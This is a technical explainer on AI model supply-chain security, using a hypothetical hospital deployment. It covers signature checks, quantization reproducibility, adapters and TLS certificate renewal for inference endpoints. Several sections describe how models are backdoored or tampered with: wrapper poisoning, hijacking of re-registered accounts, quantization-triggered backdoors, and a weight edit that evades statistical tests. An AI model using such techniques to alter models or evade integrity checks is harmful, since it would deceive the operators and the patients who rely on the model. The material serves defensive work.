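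Kliukovkin adds that the operator checks files already on disk and has no information about how KServe fetched them. It also can't require a particular digest, so any model from the accepted signer will pass. The documentation still described the operator as a proof of concept in March 2026, although Red Hat distributes it in its product catalogue.

### Between the check and the use

Suppose the init container hashes weights-2.safetensors at 10:00, gets the correct digest, and exits. At 10:01 another container in the same pod, which can also write to the file, replaces it, and at 10:02 the model server loads the altered weights. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

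Making the files read-only for the model server doesn't protect them if another container can write to them. The hospital should give write access only to the program that downloads the files. Kliukovkin's proposal wouldn't stop another container from changing them, since it assumes that the machine and every container in the pod are trustworthy. He also points out that when a model server crashes and restarts inside the same pod, Kubernetes doesn't run the init container again. The server then reloads files that were last checked when the pod started, perhaps weeks earlier.

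The operator can repeat its check at intervals, such as every ten minutes. If a later check fails, the operator logs the error and reports the pod as not ready. Kubernetes would normally stop sending the pod new requests, but the model server keeps running. The size of the model limits how often the check can run. On the disk in Kliukovkin's test, one pass over 140 GB would take about 20 minutes.

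A serving program can close the gap by reading each file into memory once, hashing that copy, and sending the same copy to the GPU. Hashing the file on disk and then reopening it to load the weights would leave the gap open. Sentry, the research system that hashes weights in GPU memory, checks them even later. After either check, someone who controls the machine could still alter its memory or replace the serving program, and outsiders would need hardware attestation to detect this.

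### Templates and configuration outside the signature

These checks protect only the files that the signature covers. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, showed that an attacker can alter a model's answers through files the signature doesn't cover. They left the weights alone and changed the wrapper, which is the code and templates that build the prompt and format the answer, and a configuration file that the wrapper reads. When the two matched in a particular way, the wrapper added a harmless banner to the model's answer. Similar code at the hospital could delete a drug warning from a finished discharge letter.

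Across 15 models, the attack succeeded in 90% to 100% of cases without any defence. When the weights were signed but the wrapper and configuration were not, it succeeded in 73% to 82%. The drop should not count as protection, since signing the weights has no effect on unsigned code. The hidden condition itself worked every time, and Arif and colleagues attribute the figures below 100% to differences in how software displayed, parsed or filtered the answers.

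Arif and colleagues write that signing the entire bundle and verifying it at inference time prevents the attack "by construction". This follows from how signatures work, and they did not measure it separately. It also assumes that the verifier accepts only the original publisher's signature. They consider such complete signing rare on open model hubs, where people expect to edit templates and configuration files.

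An OMS signature covers the chat template and configuration if the publisher keeps them in the model's directory and doesn't put them on the ignore list. The hospital's code for formatting letters is probably in the application's container image and needs a separate signature.

Arif and colleagues also propose checking the wrapper on every request. Their software compares the wrapper's digest with a trusted one and logs the result, which adds less than 0.5% to the response time. Before hashing, it removes the spaces at the start of each line so that harmless reformatting doesn't cause an error. But in Python, those spaces determine which lines belong to an "if" statement, so an attacker could change what the program does without changing the digest. Hashing the exact bytes avoids this problem, though any reformatting would then require a new approval.

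### Rules that accept the wrong model

#### Any valid signature

A rule for checking signatures has to name the accepted signers, because one that only requires a valid signature will accept anyone's. Kyverno lets administrators list the signers, each with the provider that confirms that signer's identity, or specify a public key.

The identity has to match exactly. IBM's instructions for its signed Granite models give the signing address as both granite.preview@ibm.com and Granite.Preview@ibm.com. Case-sensitive software would accept only one of them. Staff who encounter such an error may be tempted to loosen the rule until the model passes.

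Requiring a particular signer doesn't rule out an old version or a different model from the same publisher. Kliukovkin therefore also proposes checking the model's name and, if available, its version. The hospital can apply a stricter check by comparing the model's digest with the digest of version 3, which is already in its approval.

A missing signature can also be a sign of tampering. When attackers compromised Ultralytics, a computer-vision library, in December 2024, the first malicious releases came from the project's real release workflow and had valid signed statements. Nesbitt recounts that a later batch, uploaded with a stolen password-like token, had none. Requiring the statements would have stopped only the later batch.

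#### A tag in place of a digest

A tag is a readable label, such as "v3" or "latest", that a registry's owner can move from one set of files to another. If an admission controller checks the files behind "v3" at 10:00 and the server downloads "v3" at 10:05, someone could move the tag in between. The controller should look up the tag once, check the digest it finds, and write that digest into the pod's description so that the server requests those exact files.

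Developers who load models straight from Hugging Face face a similar problem, because a request that contains only the author and model name fetches the latest version. Saraf and Balassiano advise adding the identifier of a commit, which is a recorded state of the model's files. Developers must still trust Hugging Face to return the right files for that commit, so this doesn't replace a signature check.

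#### The wrong registry

Suppose the hospital's software searches for a model in both an internal registry and a public one, and picks the highest version number. An attacker who learns the name of an internal model could publish "version 99" under that name in the public registry. This attack, called dependency confusion, is well known from ordinary software. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) reports that the researcher Alex Birsan used it successfully in 2021 against Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than 30 other organisations.

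The usual defence is a setting that assigns each group of names to one registry. If the setting is missing or wrong, the software installs the attacker's package without an error, and the installed files don't show where they came from. McCann compared eight software distribution systems and found none that both required a signature from the registry and made users' software check it. NuGet, Microsoft's package system, came closest, but its registry signatures are optional and its installer doesn't check them by default.

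McCann proposes that every registry sign each package it distributes with its own key, in addition to the publisher's signature. The user's software would store the fingerprint of the registry's key and reject packages from any other registry. In tests on small packages, verification took one to two milliseconds.

McCann proves that the attack would have zero probability if nobody can steal the registry's key. An attacker who can edit the user's settings might also replace the stored fingerprint, so McCann recommends keeping it in a separate protected file. The design has no way to revoke a stolen key, and it doesn't help someone who mistypes a name. For the hospital, a registry signature would show which route a model took, but it would add little protection at load time, because a server that accepts only the approved digest would reject any other model, whichever registry supplied it.

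#### A re-registered account

A model's name can also pass to a new owner within one registry. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's account and the model's name. Saraf and Balassiano found that when an author deletes an account, anyone can register the old account name and upload a new model under the old path. Programs that still request the old model by name then download the new one.

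If the author deleted the account, requests fail until someone claims the name, so users have some warning. The attack is harder to notice if the author first transferred the model to another account, for example after an acquisition. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so downloads keep working. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and users receive the attacker's model with no interruption.

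Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offered models from Hugging Face. On both, they found listed models whose authors had deleted their accounts. Each time, they registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own computer. When they deployed the model, they could run commands on the machine that hosted it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim, and several vulnerable models on Kaggle.

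The researchers reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment on Vertex AI. When the study appeared that September, anyone who fetched models by name alone was still at risk.

A publisher's signature normally exposes the substitution, because the new owner of the account doesn't have the old publisher's key. This may not hold if the model hub itself confirms the signer's identity, as in Kaggle's signing prototype. Such a hub should either never reuse account names or add a permanent account number to the certificate, as Fulcio does for GitHub workflows.

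### Who signs and who checks in late 2026

| System | Who signs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's NGC catalogue | NVIDIA, for the models it publishes | Customers, with a separate command |
| Kaggle | Kaggle, in the uploader's name, in a 2025 prototype | Kaggle, and users who want to repeat the check |
| Hugging Face | Individual publishers, if they choose to | Users, with a separate command |
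| KServe | Not applicable | No built-in check, but a proposal under review |
| vLLM and SGLang, two common serving programs | Not applicable | Apparently no built-in check |

NVIDIA has gone furthest with signing. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that signed models have a "Signed" badge in the company's catalogue. The badge is only a notice on a web page, so customers still have to download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate and then run the verification command. The instructions fetch the certificate from the same NGC service as the model. An attacker who controlled that service could replace all three, so the hospital should obtain the certificate once, confirm it through another channel, and keep its own copy.

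It is less clear how much Kaggle signs. OpenSSF lists it among the hubs that have integrated OMS, but describes the work as an experiment and a prototype in the same 2025 case study. On Hugging Face, publishers can add a signature file to their models, but the hub does not appear to require or verify one. Arif and colleagues uploaded a demonstration of their attack there, and it ran without any security warning.

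The evidence about serving programs is indirect. The closest existing work Kliukovkin found to his proposal was Sigstore's operator, which is an add-on rather than a feature of any serving program. Unless the hospital adds a signature check itself, its servers will probably load an altered model just as they would a genuine one.

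## Models that change after they are signed

A publisher's signature covers the files that existed at signing, but many organisations run different files. Google describes at least three stages in a typical AI application: one team trains a large model, another fine-tunes it for a particular task, and developers build the result into a program. Somebody may also quantize the model to save memory or merge it with others. Fine-tuning, quantizing and merging all produce new weight files with new digests.

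Suppose version 3 has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 GB at 16 bits each. The hospital's GPU has only 48 GB of memory, so staff download a 4-bit copy of a little over 35 GB that a volunteer uploaded to a public hub. Even if the volunteer converted the model honestly, the signature check fails because the publisher's manifest doesn't list this file.

If the volunteer signed the copy, the hospital would know who made it, but not whether the volunteer had started from version 3 or had altered any weights. Someone who plants a backdoor while quantizing can also give the result a valid signature. To check that the copy came from the original, someone has to repeat the quantization from the signed weights and compare the results. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how often outsiders have enough information to do that.

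### What determines a quantized file

Liu and Tsai studied GGUF, a file format for llama.cpp and Ollama, two popular programs for running models on local computers. They write the quantized file Q as the output of a transformation T:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

| Symbol | Input | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| W | Source weights | The full-precision GGUF file, usually at 16 bits |
| θ | Recipe | The number format for each table of weights |
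| C | Calibration data | Statistics on which weights matter most, from running the model on sample text |
| M | Other components | Tokenizer, chat template and metadata |
| E | Environment | llama.cpp release, compiler, compiler settings and processor type |

If a publisher leaves any of these unspecified, several different files may all be legitimate results, and an outsider can't tell which digest to expect.

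The test comes from ordinary software, where the reproducible-builds movement asks independent people to compile a program again and check that they get the same bytes. Over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, pass. Liu and Tsai define a similar figure for models, the Independent Verifiability Rate (IVR):

IVR = files that an outsider can reproduce bit for bit / files evaluated

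### A census of 198 repositories

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. They read the header of one file from each repository and checked whether an outsider could obtain the source weights and calibration data and find a record of the quantizing software and its environment. None of the 198 passed.

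This result was almost inevitable because GGUF has no standard field for the build environment. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the model cards (the descriptions that publishers write). Nineteen cards listed the llama.cpp release, but none listed the compiler, the processor type or the floating-point setting that later turned out to matter.

The census shows that publishers disclosed too little for this procedure, but some of the files can still be reproduced. For 148 repositories, only the environment record was missing. That count is generous, because the parent model's weights were accepted as the source for a fine-tuned model. If the repository itself must contain full-precision weights, the number with both weights and calibration data available falls to 111. An outsider can guess the environment and check whether the digests match. At least three of the 198 files can be reproduced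 this way, and the true number is unknown.

### Reproducing eight files

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories, all by one publisher who discloses more than most. The files were 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Qwen models with 0.8 to 7 billion parameters. They compared the digest of each table of weights rather than of the whole file, because the quantizing program writes the calibration file's path on the publisher's computer into the metadata.

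| Information used | Reproduced on x86 | Reproduced on arm64 |
|---|---|---|
| Model card, published weights and calibration data | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| The same, plus the exact recipe | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| The same, plus the floating-point setting | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

(x86 processors run most PCs and servers, and arm64 processors run recent Apple computers.)

The model card gives the recipe only as a label such as "Q4_K_M", which refers to a standard preset. For the newer Qwen models, the publisher departed from that preset by keeping some tables at higher precision. The file's header lists the format of every table, so a careful outsider can recover the recipe from it. The card was also insufficient for an IBM Granite model from the same publisher. Its information reproduced 263 of the model's 363 tables, while the full recipe reproduced them all.

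Two of the three remaining failures on arm64 were trivial. One table in each file contained all-zero blocks, which the two types of processor store as different bytes with the same numerical value. The third file, a 4-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter model, failed on both platforms. Its older llama.cpp release adapts the compiled code to the processor it is compiled on, and none of six builds matched the publisher's.

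Calibration data caused a further problem. Liu and Tsai recomputed one model's calibration statistics from the same text, with the same llama.cpp release. None of the 186 entries matched the published values exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, but quantizing with the recomputed statistics changed 141 of the model's 335 tables. A publisher therefore has to supply the computed statistics, because a link to the text isn't enough.

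### How rounding changes the stored weights

Quantization stores each weight w as a small whole number called a code, and gives a block of weights a shared scale s. In a simplified version, the code is w/s rounded to the nearest whole number, and the program that runs the model multiplies the code by s to recover an approximate weight. The quantizer tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest total error, counting errors more heavily if the calibration data marks them as important.

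Take a block with three weights, 0.34, −0.17 and 0.47, and two candidate scales:

| Scale | Codes | Weights recovered | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3, −2, 5 | 0.30, −0.20, 0.50 | 0.0034 |
| 0.11 | 3, −2, 4 | 0.33, −0.22, 0.44 | 0.0035 |

The quantizer chooses 0.10. When two candidates are even closer than these, a tiny rounding difference can reverse the choice, changing the stored scale and possibly some of the codes.

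Processors differ in how they round a·b + c. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 1.14 − 1.40. The exact product is 1.4022. If the processor rounds the product first, it gets 1.40 − 1.40 = 0. A fused multiply-add rounds once, at the end, and gives 0.0022. Compilers may replace a separate multiply and add with a fused one, which is called floating-point contraction. In the llama.cpp releases where the contraction setting decided the outcome, the default arm64 build fused the operations and the default x86 build did not.

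A llama.cpp contributor had already identified this cause in July 2026 and proposed the compiler setting `-ffp-contract=off` as a remedy. Liu and Tsai confirmed it by quantizing a 1.5-billion-parameter model into four formats on an Apple computer and an x86 Linux machine. With default builds, only the 8-bit format, which has no scale search, produced the same output on both machines. All four formats matched when the builds used `-ffp-contract=off`.

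The setting barely reduced quality. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%, which is within measurement error. That test covered one small model in one 4-bit format. As of September 2026, llama.cpp's developers had not adopted the change, and it can't help with files that publishers have already quantized without recording how.

### A manifest for the quantization

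Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model sign a manifest of all five inputs. For the volunteer's copy of version 3, it might look like this, with invented digests:

```
output
  version 3, 4-bit GGUF       digest 6e20
inputs
  publisher's signed files    digest b71e
  16-bit GGUF                 digest 2c9d
  recipe                      format of each table, digest 17e4
  calibration statistics      digest 83fa
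  tokenizer and template      digest f05b
environment
  llama.cpp b10603, clang, arm64, contraction off
```

Independent rebuilders would repeat the quantization, compare their output with the quantized file, and publish signed reports of the result in a transparency log. The hospital could read those reports instead of repeating the quantization itself. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose an altered file if all honest rebuilds produce the same bytes.

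The line for the publisher's signed files matters because whoever quantizes a model often makes the 16-bit GGUF too, and could alter the weights at that stage. Anyone who rebuilt the quantized model from that file would reproduce the alteration and report a match. Liu and Tsai repeated the conversion to 16-bit GGUF for one model and got exactly the published file, so outsiders can sometimes check every step back to the original weights.

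If the hospital has the staff, a simpler option is to quantize version 3 itself, record the settings, and sign the result. Another is to use a file quantized by the original publisher, if there is one. IBM's *gguf* repository, for example, contains an automated process for converting, testing and releasing Granite models in GGUF. If the publisher signs the quantized file, the hospital doesn't have to trust a volunteer, although outsiders still can't check the conversion without the manifest.

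The hospital needs a new approval no matter who quantizes the model. The existing approval covers digest b71e, and the safety group tested the 16-bit weights.

#### When the bytes don't match

If rebuilders can't recreate the original environment, they have to judge whether the differences between builds look innocent. Honest builds of the 1.5-billion-parameter model differed in about 0.2% of their weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. Changing a 4-bit code by one step moves a weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, so crude tampering is easy to notice.

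But the test has to tolerate the largest difference that could occur without tampering. Liu and Tsai estimate that an attacker could scatter up to about two million one-step changes through this model before a verifier who didn't know the environment could be sure of tampering. A targeted attack needs far fewer changes. They made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by slightly changing the numbers that represent a single word. All three of their statistical tests missed the edit. The same approach worked on a second prompt and failed on a third.

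Checking a random sample of blocks is no substitute for a full rebuild either. If an attacker has altered m of a model's N blocks and a verifier rebuilds k of them, the chance of finding at least one altered block is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k) ≥ 1 − e^(−km/N)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. To have a 95% chance of catching 100 altered blocks, the verifier must rebuild about 810,000. To catch a single altered block with the same probability, it must rebuild 95% of the model. It also needs the full source file, about 14 GB, to confirm that the sampled weights are the signed ones.

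#### When the bytes match and the model is still harmful

An exact match proves only that the volunteer quantized the weights faithfully. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab et al., 2025) presents an attack in which the publisher prepares source weights that behave normally at full precision but misbehave once converted to GGUF. The volunteer does nothing wrong, and everyone who rebuilds the file gets the same harmful result. Similarly, the manifest records which calibration statistics the volunteer used but doesn't show that they were harmless. The hospital's best protection is to test the quantized file itself, although tests can still miss a hidden trigger.

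The compiler setting also applies only to llama.cpp's quantization, which runs on the CPU. Liu and Tsai did not test GPTQ or AWQ, two common methods that run on GPUs. These methods may not give repeatable results, and if they don't, outsiders would have to rely on hardware attestation of the conversion.

### What the IETF draft would record

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records from the training data through the weights, quantization and deployment to each answer. Each record contains the digest of the previous one. The document is an individual draft, which anyone may submit to the IETF, and is not a standard. The March 2026 version expired on 2 October, after a revision in August.

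The quantization record in the March version would connect the volunteer's file to the publisher's, which a signature on the file alone can't do. It contains less than a rebuilder needs, however:

| Input | Liu and Tsai's manifest | March draft |
|---|---|---|
| Source weights | Digest | Digest and the publisher's signature |
| Recipe | Format of each table | Name of the method, such as "gguf-q4_k_m" |
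| Calibration data | Digest | Nothing |
| Environment | Release, compiler setting and processor type | Name and digest of the quantizing program |
| Tokenizer and template | Included | No separate entry |

The hospital can use the program's digest to check whether it has the same copy of llama.cpp, but not to work out how to compile an equivalent one for another type of processor. Liu and Tsai found that the August revision still didn't require calibration data or a usable description of the environment.

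The draft relies mainly on error limits instead of a rebuild. The record gives the largest difference and the mean squared difference between source and quantized weights in each layer, and verifiers should reject a model whose errors are too large. This would catch a damaged layer or clumsy tampering. It would probably miss the edit to a single word's numbers, which changes only a few weights, and those only slightly. It could also miss a model that turns harmful after quantization, which the draft lists as a threat, because quantizing such a model without tampering could produce ordinary errors.

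The draft also leaves the chat template out of the original model's digest, which it computes from the weight tables alone. A GGUF file normally contains the template, so the quantized file's digest covers it, but the verifier has no signed original template to compare it with.

Sharif mentions fine-tuning as an optional stage in a model's life but defines no record for it, or for adapters or merges. The weights record refers to training data but has no field for a parent model. If the hospital fine-tuned version 3 on its own letters, it could use this format to describe its dataset but not to record version 3 as the parent model.

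### Fine-tuned models

Outsiders normally can't check fine-tuning by repeating it, just as they can't with the original training. The hospital can sign its fine-tuned model and name version 3 as the parent in a build provenance record, but outsiders would have to trust the hospital or its build platform about what happened in between.

Two research proposals would replace that trust with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a verifier check that a statement is true without seeing the private data behind it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that a model was made from a public starting model using a declared training program and a dataset that the developer committed to in advance. Shang (2026) proposes a proof that a fine-tuned model differs from a trusted base only in ways that a policy allows, such as a limited type of update. This would expose a supplier who claimed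 a small adjustment but had replaced much of the model. A permitted change can still be harmful, because even a small adapter can contain a backdoor.

### Adapters

A LoRA adapter leaves the base model's files alone. For a table of weights W, it supplies two much smaller tables, A and B, and the server computes

y = Wx + BAx

for an input x. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a typical rank of 8, A and B together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. One copy of the base can therefore serve many departments, each with its own adapter.

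The volunteer's quantized copy fails the signature check, so staff know that something has changed. But an adapter leaves the files of version 3 intact, so the publisher's signature still verifies even though the answers come from W + BA, which the publisher never signed. Some servers can load adapters on demand, long after the check at startup. The hospital's software therefore has to verify each adapter when the server loads it.

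The base and the adapter should have separate signatures, since they usually come from different people and neither can vouch for the other's work. Another signed statement has to specify which adapter belongs with which base. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) call the lack of cryptographic links between such claims and the files themselves a core gap in the supply chain, and propose refusing files without these links before training, fine-tuning or deployment.

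An adapter usually identifies its base model only by a name in a configuration file. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) found an adapter whose Hugging Face page listed it for Llama 3.1 but whose configuration file named Llama 3. When they added it to a Llama 3.1 model that already contained four suitable adapters, the model's score on a set of school maths problems fell from 61.5% to 38.1%. A quick comparison on ten short prompts had shown nothing unusual.

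They also sampled 80 public adapters that turned up in searches for two particular models. Only six named the right base and had more than a negligible effect. Many of the others would work properly with the base they name, but someone who picks an adapter from search results can easily end up with a mismatch. If the adapter's signed statement included a digest of the base, software could refuse the wrong pairing automatically.

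The statement must also record how the parts were combined. When Aharon and colleagues merged the same four adapters into the base at full strength, the model scored 61.5% on the maths problems. At half strength it scored 70.1%, close to the 70.7% of the base alone. Two people could therefore produce quite different models from identical signed files. For a merged model, the statement must include the digest of every part, the merging method, the strength of each adapter and the software version. Merging is arithmetic, so an outsider with that information could in principle repeat it, subject to the same rounding problems as quantization.

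An adapter can also pass tests on a full-precision base and misbehave on a quantized copy of the same base, as *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed. If the hospital runs a cardiology adapter on the 4-bit version 3, the safety group should test exactly that pair. Its approval should then list the digests of the 4-bit file and the adapter, along with the adapter's strength, and the server should refuse any other combination.

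## Issuing and renewing certificates for inference endpoints

A client that sends a request over the network can check only the endpoint's certificate, which must name the right server and still be valid. It has no access to the model's files or their signatures. A publicly trusted endpoint certificate now lasts at most 200 days, and the limit will fall to 47 days in 2029. Organisations with many endpoints therefore need software that replaces certificates without interrupting the model's responses.

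Suppose the hospital opens its discharge-letter service to outside clinics at api.hospital.example. The clinics' computers don't have the hospital's root certificate, so this address needs a certificate from a public CA. Behind it, a gateway checks each clinic's login, a router picks a free machine, and GPU workers run version 3. Connections between these three programs stay inside the hospital and can use certificates from its private CA.

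### Public certificates with ACME

ACME (Automatic Certificate Management Environment) is a protocol that lets a program order certificates from a CA without human help. For the hospital's public address, the process has six steps:

1. The ACME client, a program on the gateway, creates an account with the CA and orders a certificate for api.hospital.example.
2. The CA sends a random token. The client publishes a value derived from it in a place that only someone in control of the name could change.
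3. The CA looks for the value there. If it finds it, it authorises the account to obtain certificates for the name.
4. The client generates a key pair and sends a certificate signing request, which contains the name and the public key. It signs the request with the private key, which never leaves the gateway.
5. The CA submits a preliminary version of the certificate to public certificate transparency logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, and the CA includes these timestamps in the final certificate.
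6. The client downloads the certificate, installs it, and tells the gateway to load it.

Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025) lists three ways to complete the second step. With HTTP-01, the client puts a file on the web server. With TLS-ALPN-01, it answers a special TLS connection. With DNS-01, it adds a text record to the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses.

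DNS-01 also works for servers that the CA can't reach from the internet, but the client needs permission to edit DNS records. Anyone who stole the client's DNS credentials could redirect the clinics to another server and obtain a genuine certificate for it. Let's Encrypt is helping to standardise DNS-PERSIST-01, which uses the same DNS record for every renewal, so staff could add the record once by hand and the client would need no access to DNS. In December 2025, Let's Encrypt expected to offer this method during 2026.

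Certificate transparency logs use hash trees, as Rekor does for signatures. The hospital can monitor these logs for certificates in its name that it didn't order. The logs also publish every hostname listed in a logged certificate, so a certificate for `cardiology-trial.hospital.example` would reveal the trial before the hospital announced it. A wildcard certificate for `*.hospital.example` hides the individual names, but anyone who stole its private key could impersonate any server directly under `hospital.example`.

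### Lifetimes from 200 days to 47

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) reduces the maximum lifetime of public TLS certificates from 398 days to 47 in stages. According to *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025), the maximum falls to 200 days on 15 March 2026, 100 days on 15 March 2027, and 47 days on 15 March 2029.

The ballot passed with votes from 25 certificate authorities and all four participating browser makers. Five authorities abstained, and nobody voted against it. Its proposers argued that a certificate records facts that were true on the day of issue, and that a domain may change hands afterwards. They also considered expiry dates far more dependable than the services that report revoked certificates. If researchers find a weakness in an algorithm, certificates that use it will also go out of use sooner.

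One of the abstaining authorities, TWCA of Taiwan, called the step from 100 days to 47 too drastic. According to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, TWCA feared that websites without automatic renewal might return to unencrypted HTTP, because browsers show only a subtle warning for it. The hospital could not reasonably send clinical notes over unencrypted HTTP, so it has to automate renewal.

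Proof of control over the domain will also need automation. A CA could previously reuse a check for up to 398 days, and the ballot reduces this to 10 days. Google adds that the Forum is retiring 11 older methods of checking, including phone calls, emails and physical mail, by March 2028.

Let's Encrypt is shortening certificate lifetimes faster than the Forum requires. Its default lifetime will fall from 90 days to 64 on 10 February 2027, according to its *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026). Customers can already choose 45-day or 6-day certificates, and 45 days will become the default on 16 February 2028. From that date, Let's Encrypt will reuse a domain check for only seven hours, so nearly every renewal will require a new check.

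#### The load for 500 endpoints

Let's Encrypt advises renewing after about two-thirds of a certificate's lifetime. For N endpoints with separate certificates that last L days, this gives

renewals per year = N × 365 / (⅔ × L)

For 500 endpoints, the results are:

| Lifetime | Where it applies | Renewals per year | Days left if a renewal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 days | Public maximum since March 2026 | 1,370 | 67 |
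| 100 days | Public maximum from March 2027 | 2,740 | 33 |
| 64 days | Let's Encrypt default from February 2027 | 4,280 | 21 |
| 47 days | Public maximum from March 2029 | 5,820 | 16 |
| 45 days | Let's Encrypt option, default from February 2028 | 6,080 | 15 |
| 6 days | Let's Encrypt option | 45,600 | 2 |

If a manual renewal takes half an hour, the 200-day certificates require about 685 hours of work a year and the 47-day ones about 2,900, which is more than one full-time job. Automation doesn't remove all of this work. If 0.5% of automatic renewals fail, staff would have to fix about seven a year at 200 days and 29 at 47 days, with much less time to fix each one before the certificate expires. With 6-day certificates, a failure on Friday evening could take the endpoint down on Sunday.

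Existing scripts may depend on the old lifetimes. A script that renews 60 days after issue worked well with 90-day certificates. With a 64-day certificate, it leaves four days to fix a failure, and with a 45-day certificate, it runs 15 days too late. Let's Encrypt suggests searching scripts and written procedures for fixed numbers such as 60, 80 and 83. A better method is ACME Renewal Information (ARI), through which the CA tells each client when to renew.

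#### Monitoring

Alerts need similar changes. An alert set for 30 days before expiry would go off for every healthy 47-day certificate, because the scheduled renewal happens with only 16 days left. The hospital could instead send the alert when a quarter of the lifetime remains, which for these certificates is about four days after a missed renewal.

The monitoring program should connect to each endpoint as a client would and read the certificate it receives. Encryption Consulting's *Stronger Security with TLS Certificates in 47-day Validity by 2029* warns about certificates that an organisation renews but never deploys. The new certificate may be on the server's disk while the running program still has the old one in memory. A monitor that reads only the file would then report success until the endpoint failed.

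Expiry is unusually disruptive because every client that checks the certificate fails at the same time. On 3 February 2020, Microsoft Teams was down for about three hours after Microsoft let an authentication certificate expire. If the hospital's endpoint certificate expired, version 3 would keep running, but the clinics' programs would refuse to connect. Somebody might then turn off certificate checks so that the letters could resume.

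Operators may also have to replace a certificate months before it expires. The Chrome Root Program describes such a case from October 2026 in *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*. The certificate authority (CA) eMudhra had generated eight of its CA keys with almost no randomness, so outsiders could easily work out the private keys. Chrome blocked those keys immediately, and eMudhra later announced that it would leave the public TLS business and move its customers to other CAs. The hospital should therefore set up and test an account with a second CA in advance. If its DNS records restrict which CAs may issue certificates for the domain, they need to allow both.

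### Chrome's March 2027 change

Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on 3 December that Chrome will stop trusting certain CA keys on 15 March 2027. The affected keys are for ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature algorithm, and use the P-256 curve. If a website's certificate depends on one of these keys, Chrome will show a full-page warning instead of the site.

The rule covers every CA certificate in the chain above the website's own: roots, intermediates (the CAs that a root certifies for everyday work) and cross-certificates, in which one CA vouches for another (Hurst, 2026, *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*). The rule doesn't cover the website's own key, or private CAs that an organisation has added to Chrome. The hospital's endpoint could therefore keep its own P-256 key under a CA that uses the larger curve P-384, although Google strongly encourages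 operators to replace such P-256 keys too.

From 15 March 2027, Chrome will reject certificates that depend on a P-256 CA, regardless of when they were issued. A 200-day certificate issued under such a CA on 1 October 2026 would therefore be rejected before it expires on 19 April 2027. Few operators will have this problem. Cornelißen (2026), in *Chrome sperrt ab März Zertifikate mit P-256-CA*, reports Google figures showing that about a quarter of the valid certificates Chrome trusts depend on a P-256 CA, and that over 99% of those will expire before the deadline. The greater risk is that automatic renewal will produce another certificate under the same CA, so the hospital should check the whole chain after each renewal until March.

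The command `openssl s_client -showcerts` prints the certificate chain that a server sends. Cyber Security News Report's *Chrome will distrust P-256 CA keys on March 15, 2027* (2026) explains how to read the output. Certificate 0 is the server's own, and the rest belong to CAs. The label `prime256v1` means P-256, and `secp384r1` means P-384. On 4 December, the chain for signal.org contained a P-256 intermediate, so it would fail under Chrome's new rule. The server's own key for news.ycombinator.com was P-256, but its CAs used P-384, so it would pass. Servers often leave out the root certificate, so staff may have to check it separately.

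Whether a client fails in March depends on its software. According to Cornelißen, Microsoft will stop trusting P-256 roots in Windows on 23 February 2027 and in its Edge browser on 15 March, while Mozilla has not set a date for Firefox. Many programs that call AI services aren't browsers and have their own lists of trusted roots. The hospital's monitoring script might therefore connect normally while doctors at the clinics see a warning in Chrome. An operator whose cloud host chooses the certificates has to ask the host which CA it will use.

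In its announcement, Google mentions "increased urgency" in the move to post-quantum cryptography but doesn't explain why Chrome is singling out P-256. A day earlier, US security agencies had said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate* (Martin, 2026) reports an unconfirmed claim that P-256 is broken, meaning weaker than its designers intended. Martin also gives the less alarming explanation that Google may simply be following US government guidance, which recommends an older standard that has never permitted P-256.

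Google seems to take the matter seriously, given how many of its certificates are affected. Hurst, who founded Google's certificate authority, calculates that Google accounts for about two-thirds of the affected certificates. All nine of its ECDSA intermediates use P-256. Let's Encrypt, the largest public CA, has nothing to replace because its ECDSA authorities already use P-384.

### Mutual TLS between gateway, router and workers

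In ordinary TLS, only the server proves its identity. If the hospital used it internally, any program on the network could send a prompt directly to a GPU worker, bypassing the gateway's login check and records. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the private key. The workers can then accept connections only from the router, and the router only from the gateway.

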